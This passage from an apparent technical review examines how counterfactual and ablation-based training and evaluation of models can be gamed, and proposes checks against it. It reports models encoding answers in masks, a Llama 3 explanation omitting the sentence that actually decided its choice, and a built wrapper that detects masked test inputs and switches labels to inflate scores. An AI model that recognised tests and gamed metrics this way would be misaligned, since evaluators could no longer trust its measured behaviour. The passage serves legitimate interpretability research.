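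When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it learned this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in a picture task with the same structure. They found a similar omission in explanations from Meta's Llama 3. Each film review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and a closing sentence sometimes told the reader to swap them. Puli and colleagues asked the model to list every word it had based its selection on. On more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

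An optimiser can also search directly for words that make a fixed evaluator give the desired label. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review most typical of that label, without using any information about how the classifier had reached its prediction. Given ten of these words, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass their test for encoding. If they knew the evaluator's weights, they could search for a single word that made it give the desired label.

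#### Which training methods have this opening

PAPO's random patches avoid this problem, but the risk is greater when a method chooses the mask based on the individual case. AtManRL, for example, fits an attention mask to restore one particular answer. Its language model can't readily learn a code for these masks because it never trains on the masked runs. But the fitting could still succeed by accident, as pruning did on the nonsense task. A useful control would fit masks to wrong answers and measure how often they produce those answers with equally small changes.

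Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization is closer to the joint training that produced codes in L2X, because its editor learns which steps to change while the language model learns to respond to the changes. The reward only requires the answer to change, so the two could satisfy it with a single recognisable sign that the text has been edited, rather than a separate signal for each answer. Testing the trained model with edits from an independent editor would show whether the two had developed such a sign, but it would not detect a general habit of switching answers after any error.

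### A model that recognises the test

Most of these cases change a mask or a selection, but Hsia and colleagues changed what a model does with masked inputs. They targeted comprehensiveness, the drop in a classifier's confidence when the explanation's words are removed. They wrapped the classifier with a detector that recognised whether an input was an original text, an explanation alone, or a text with its explanation removed. Original texts went to the classifier as usual. When the explanation had been removed, the wrapper put all its confidence in a different label.

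On film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 and the explanations of the original texts didn't change. Even for randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the best unmanipulated method's 0.38. The detector didn't need to be perfect. It identified the input type correctly in 93.3% of cases for attention and 85.0% for random words.

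This is the closest case to training a model to widen its own counterfactual gap, because the ordinary predictions stay fixed while the masked ones get worse. The earlier attacks on LIME and SHAP used a detector to conceal a feature that a classifier relied on, whereas here the detector makes almost any explanation look important. The experiment's designers built the detector deliberately, so the result doesn't measure how often gradient descent would produce one.

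Low masked confidence is a practical warning sign. Removing the selected words left an average of 77.7% confidence in the original label before the manipulation and 1.6% after it. With two roughly equally common labels, a well-calibrated model that had only lost information should average at least 50%. A lower average means the masked model is using some information to avoid the original label.

This check would not detect a less extreme switch. If the wrapper gave both labels 50% whenever it detected missing words, comprehensiveness would still rise from 0.18 to nearly 0.5. To detect that switch, a researcher would have to replace the selected words with natural alternatives and see whether the prediction changes with their meaning.

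## Can better counterfactuals repair the signal?

Rewarding a model for changing its answer when something is removed doesn't specify what the new answer should be. Many of the shortcuts described so far are possible because of this. A model can guess, switch to any other option or produce nonsense, and all of these count as a change.

### Supplying the missing answer

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, supply the answer through interchange intervention training. The trainer writes a small program, called a causal model, that solves the task through named intermediate variables, and assigns each variable to a group of neurons. At each step, the network processes two inputs, a base and a source. The trainer copies one variable's neurons from the source run into the base run, makes the same substitution in the program, and trains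 the network to give the program's answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(b \mid \text{do}(n_V \leftarrow n_V(s))\big),\; \mathcal{C}\big(b \mid \text{do}(V \leftarrow V(s))\big)\Big).$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ the source, $\mathcal{N}$ the network and $\mathcal{C}$ the program. The neurons $n_V$ stand for the variable $V$, and $\ell$ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The method amounts to resample ablation with a known correct output.

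The earlier four-option question, where A is right, shows what the answer adds. Suppose the model's reasoning is replaced with reasoning that concludes B, taken from another question. If the program simply takes its answer from the reasoning, the target is B. In the table, a reward for a wide gap would favour high numbers in the third column, while interchange intervention training would favour low numbers in the fourth.

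| Behaviour after the swap | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Gap (nats) | Loss with target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new reasoning | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.03 |
| Drops A and picks among the rest | 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.33 | 1.11 |
| Guesses | 0.25 each | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| Ignores the swap | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 |

The gap is nearly the same for a model that follows the new reasoning and one that abandons its answer at random, but the targeted loss is clearly lower for the first. The toy model that only checks whether any reasoning is present belongs in the last row, which has the highest loss. A model also no longer benefits from breaking the altered run, because the loss can't be negative and approaches zero only when the model gives the intended answer.

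However, the target is only as good as the program, which requires the model to adopt a conclusion that doesn't fit its question. A similar requirement made Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization hard to defend.

#### A network that is right for the wrong reasons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes a logical "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$, another computes $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the network outputs "true" if the sum of the two units is above 1. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs.

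The program has one variable for each input, and each variable corresponds to one hidden unit. One swap takes the first unit's value from a run on (1, 0) and the second unit's from a run on (0, 1). Both variables are 1, so the program outputs "true". But the units hold 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the network matches the program on 81.25% of them. One training update raises this to 100%.

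Geiger and colleagues point out that no input can put the network into the state this swap creates. Their method therefore still uses off-distribution states, but it gives the network a correct target in them, as training on masked inputs with true labels does. The update also left all four ordinary answers unchanged, so a network can score perfectly on swaps without improving its ordinary behaviour.

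Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the program is an accurate summary of the network's internal computation, in the sense that every matched swap has the same effect on both.

#### How much did swapping hidden states add?

Their main experiment uses pictures that contain four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit points to one of the others, and the network has to name that digit. In the test pictures, certain digits appear in positions where they never appeared during training.

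| Training | Test pictures answered correctly | Test swaps that match the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange interventions, same position only | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Ordinary, with digits swapped in the pictures | 90.90% | 92.00% |

The last two rows show that most of the improvement from 0% to 94% came from moving digits to new positions, which supplied the combinations missing from the training data. The gain disappeared when swaps could only move a digit's hidden values to the same position in another picture. Cutting and pasting the pictures themselves did nearly as well as the unrestricted swaps, without any intervention inside the network.

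The third row also shows that scores on the trained counterfactual can be misleading. That network matched the program on 99.47% of swaps between training pictures but only 16.88% of swaps between test pictures.

The result was different on a language task, where Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge how two sentences relate. Training on text with swapped phrases led to perfect accuracy, but few internal swaps matched the program. Interchange intervention training reached nearly 100% on both measures when the researchers placed the variable in the middle or later layers. Swapping phrases can therefore teach a model the right behavior without controlling where it stores the information. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. A low internal score may only mean that the model keeps the information somewhere other than where the researchers chose.

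The method's main drawback is that someone has to write the program and assign its variables to neurons. In the digit task, the assignment worked only in an early layer, with each quarter of the layer aligned with its own digit. It didn't work in layers near the output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results. For open-ended reasoning, nobody can write down the intermediate variables in advance, so a trainer would have to use a crude one such as "the answer follows from the reasoning".

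### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

Swaps like the one in the two-unit network create unnatural combinations, which Grant and colleagues try to limit with a modified Counterfactual Latent loss. They start from distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state that gives each variable its own directions, then swaps values only along those directions. A single concept typically extends over many neurons that also help represent other concepts, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Abstraction*, so swapping whole neurons is often too imprecise.

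The new loss adds a target for the hidden state as well as for the answer. Suppose that a swap should leave one variable at −1 and set another to 3. Grant and colleagues average all the recorded natural states that have those two values, then penalise the swapped state for departing from that average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \sum_i \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat z_i - z_i \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat z_i, z_i) \right),$$

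where $\hat z_i$ is the part of the swapped state that encodes variable $i$, and $z_i$ is the same part of the average. The penalty ignores directions that encode no variable, because differences there shouldn't affect the answer.

They tested it on artificial hidden states with two meaningful features and 64 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Compared with training on answers alone, the new loss reduced the earth mover's distance between swapped and natural states from 0.043 to 0.024 along the meaningful features. The share of swaps that gave the intended answer fell only slightly, from 98.1% to 97.7%. The loss also helped when they learned the directions on four classes and tested them on four others, which suggests that it found directions closer to the real ones.

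Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modest result in a very simple setting. The loss penalises harmless departures along with harmful ones, and the average can also be a poor target, as their example of a hidden pathway showed.

A bigger problem for training is that Grant and colleagues froze the network's weights and trained only the rotation, which can't shrink a vector. If the weights could change too, training could shrink the relevant values to a tenth of their size and make the next layer multiply them by ten. The squared distance would fall to a hundredth of its original value, but the combination of values would be just as unnatural. A trainer would have to measure distance relative to the natural spread of the values and keep recording new natural states as the weights changed.

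### Random and adversarial ablation

The repairs so far require someone to know the task's variables. Parameter decomposition, a line of work from 2025 and 2026, instead makes the ablation test harder to pass by accident. It splits a network's weights into many simple parts that add up to the original weights. The aim is for only a few parts to matter on any one input. Because the method removes parts of the weights, it doesn't need a replacement activation.

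*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the approach, explains why it isn't enough to remove all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and check that the output stays the same. Suppose a model doubles its input using a single weight of 2, and someone proposes that this weight is the sum of three parts, with 2 for small numbers, 2 for large numbers, and a remainder of −2. If we keep only the first part for small numbers and only the second for large numbers, we get the right answer each time. The test therefore supports the claim that the model has two mechanisms, although it has only one.

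Removing the parts separately exposes the mistake. With a small number, removing only the remainder leaves a weight of 4, and removing only the large-number part leaves 0. The stricter requirement is therefore that removing the unimportant parts in any combination, completely or partly, doesn't change the output. This would also rule out the pruned circuits whose removed nodes cancelled each other out.

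#### Why random masks weren't enough

Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, sample them. A small network estimates the importance $g$ of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the masked output close to the original and pushes the importances down.

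This worked well on tiny toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In one family of models, the directions of the recovered parts matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were accurate to within about 3%. But when the team moved to a language model, random masks missed serious faults because they rarely hit the worst combination.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 200 parts labelled unimportant each change an output by +0.1 or −0.1, and that these changes cancel exactly. The table gives the typical change in the output under different masks.

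| Mask | Each part's sign is the same on every input | Signs vary from input to input |
|---|---|---|
| Random fractions | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst mask for each input | 10 | 10 |
| Worst single mask for a large batch | 10 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the errors mostly average out. An adversary that keeps every positive part and removes every negative one does 25 times as much damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the decomposition against such an adversary, which adjusts the numbers $r$ by gradient ascent to make the masked output as wrong as possible. Without the adversary in training, some masks made the model's predictions worse than random.

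#### Why the adversary needs a limit

A test that gives the adversary complete freedom is too strict. Networks often store more circuits than they have neurons, and the circuits that a given input doesn't use still add a little noise, which the second column of the table represents. An adversary that can choose a new mask for each input will make the noise add up in one direction and change the output by 10, even though the decomposition is sound.

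Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use one mask for a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. This reduces the effect of noise but still shows the full effect of a systematic fault. The restriction also matches how people would use the results. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove a fixed set of parts and expect the model to keep working on everything else. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues save compute by carrying the adversary's masks over from one batch to the next and updating them three times per step.

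Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. On average, about 205 of its roughly 10,000 active parts mattered at each token. Random masks changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.24. Adversarial search raised this to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. So the decomposition is robust only to weak adversaries. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because of the noise, but they would like more than this and can't yet say how much is enough.

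They also monitor two fixed masks that keep exactly the parts labelled important, but leave them out of the training loss. Training on them makes it trivial to reach almost perfect scores without the decomposition capturing any more of the original computation. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers add that their experience with the adversary casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, because those methods use random, resampled or fixed ablations.

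#### Using an adversary to train a model

In this work, the original network stays frozen and the masked run has to match it, so the method is closest to the reversed objective, which penalises a gap. Adding an adversary would make that penalty harder to evade when forbidden influences cancel. An adversary wouldn't help in the earlier example where normalisation conceals a hint, because normalisation rescales the state to the same values whatever fraction of the hint remains. That case still requires swapping in a different hint.

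If a method rewards a wide gap, the adversary has to look for the replacement that changes the output least, as optimal ablation does with constants. An adversary that maximises the change would make the signal less reliable, because it would search for the largest artifact. The search for the smallest change also needs a limit, because an adversary that can choose new reasoning for each question will insert text that names the right answer, and even a model that depends entirely on its reasoning will then show no gap.

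Suppose instead that it must use the same text for every question, and that the four answers are equally common. Against a model that reads its reasoning, the best it can do is insert uninformative text, which reduces the model to chance and gives a gap of 1.22 nats. Any text gives a gap of zero against the toy model. This constraint would reward the right model, at least in this example, but it is untested. It would also take a lot of compute, since decomposing even a very small language model took 400,000 training steps, each with several adversarial updates.

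### How to check a trained model

None of these repairs removes the need to test the result, and a good test shouldn't depend on how the training worked. The evidence so far suggests four checks:

- Swap the content of the chosen part for different natural content, and count how often the answer changes to fit it.
- Measure the gap with a type of ablation that the training never used.
- Train a control with the same penalty and the same amount of masking, but with the masks in random places.
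- Compare ordinary behaviour on new, unaltered inputs.

Suppose a model has to say whether a traffic light is red or green. It can look at the light or guess from whether the cars are moving. A trainer blacks out the light and rewards the model for a wide gap in performance between these pictures and control pictures, which have black patches of the same size elsewhere.

To test the swap, the researcher collects pairs of real photographs in which the cars look alike but the light differs in colour, and counts the pairs where the model gets both right. For the unfamiliar ablation, the researcher paints over the light with the background behind it. The numbers in the next table are hypothetical, and its last three rows are alternative outcomes of the same training.

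| Model | Gap, light blacked out | Gap, light painted over | Both photographs in a pair right | New photographs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.15 | 0.14 | 52% | 85% |
| Control, masks in random places | 0.16 | 0.15 | 58% | 89% |
| Outcome 1: greater reliance | 0.40 | 0.36 | 88% | 94% |
| Outcome 2: artifact | 0.40 | 0.15 | 52% | 85% |
| Outcome 3: artifact and regularisation | 0.40 | 0.16 | 58% | 89% |

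The training score is the same in all three outcomes. In the first, the gap remains under a different ablation, and the model follows the light when the cars provide no cue. In the second, the model has only learned to react to black patches over the light.

In the third outcome, accuracy on new photographs rose by four points, but the control improved by the same amount without masking the light. The gain therefore came from something other than greater reliance on the light. Shrestha and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on irrelevant regions. This outcome is the easiest to misread because the gap also widened, so a researcher who compared it only with the first row would report a success.

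The paired photographs are the most informative test here, because a model can't get both photographs in a pair right by detecting a patch or by relying on the cars. With 200 pairs, the sampling error on a score of 58% is about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of 30 points would be clear. Detecting smaller differences would require several training runs per method, because two runs of the same method can easily differ by about a point.

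#### Applying the checks to written reasoning

The same design works for reasoning, with some changes. The researcher can give the model reasoning from a closely related question with a different answer, and count how often the model's answer matches the conclusion of that reasoning. As in the fairer version of Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization described earlier, the researcher should let the model correct the reasoning openly before it answers, and should count open corrections separately from silent ones.

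If the training used an attention mask, rerunning the model on the text alone is a different ablation. The control could mask random tokens in the prompt and the reasoning. For ordinary behaviour, planted hints that were not used in training are useful, as are rewordings that real users might write.

When the aim is to stop a model from using something, the expected results reverse. Swapping a forbidden hint for one that favours another answer should leave the model's answer unchanged. The control shows whether the penalty reduced the influence of the hint specifically or made the model less responsive overall.

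These checks can also become less reliable when laboratories use them to choose between models. A laboratory that trains 50 models and releases the one with the best score on the paired photographs is optimising that score, even though no gradient passes through it. Laboratories can guard against this by keeping one set of pairs and one type of ablation out of every decision until the final model is ready.
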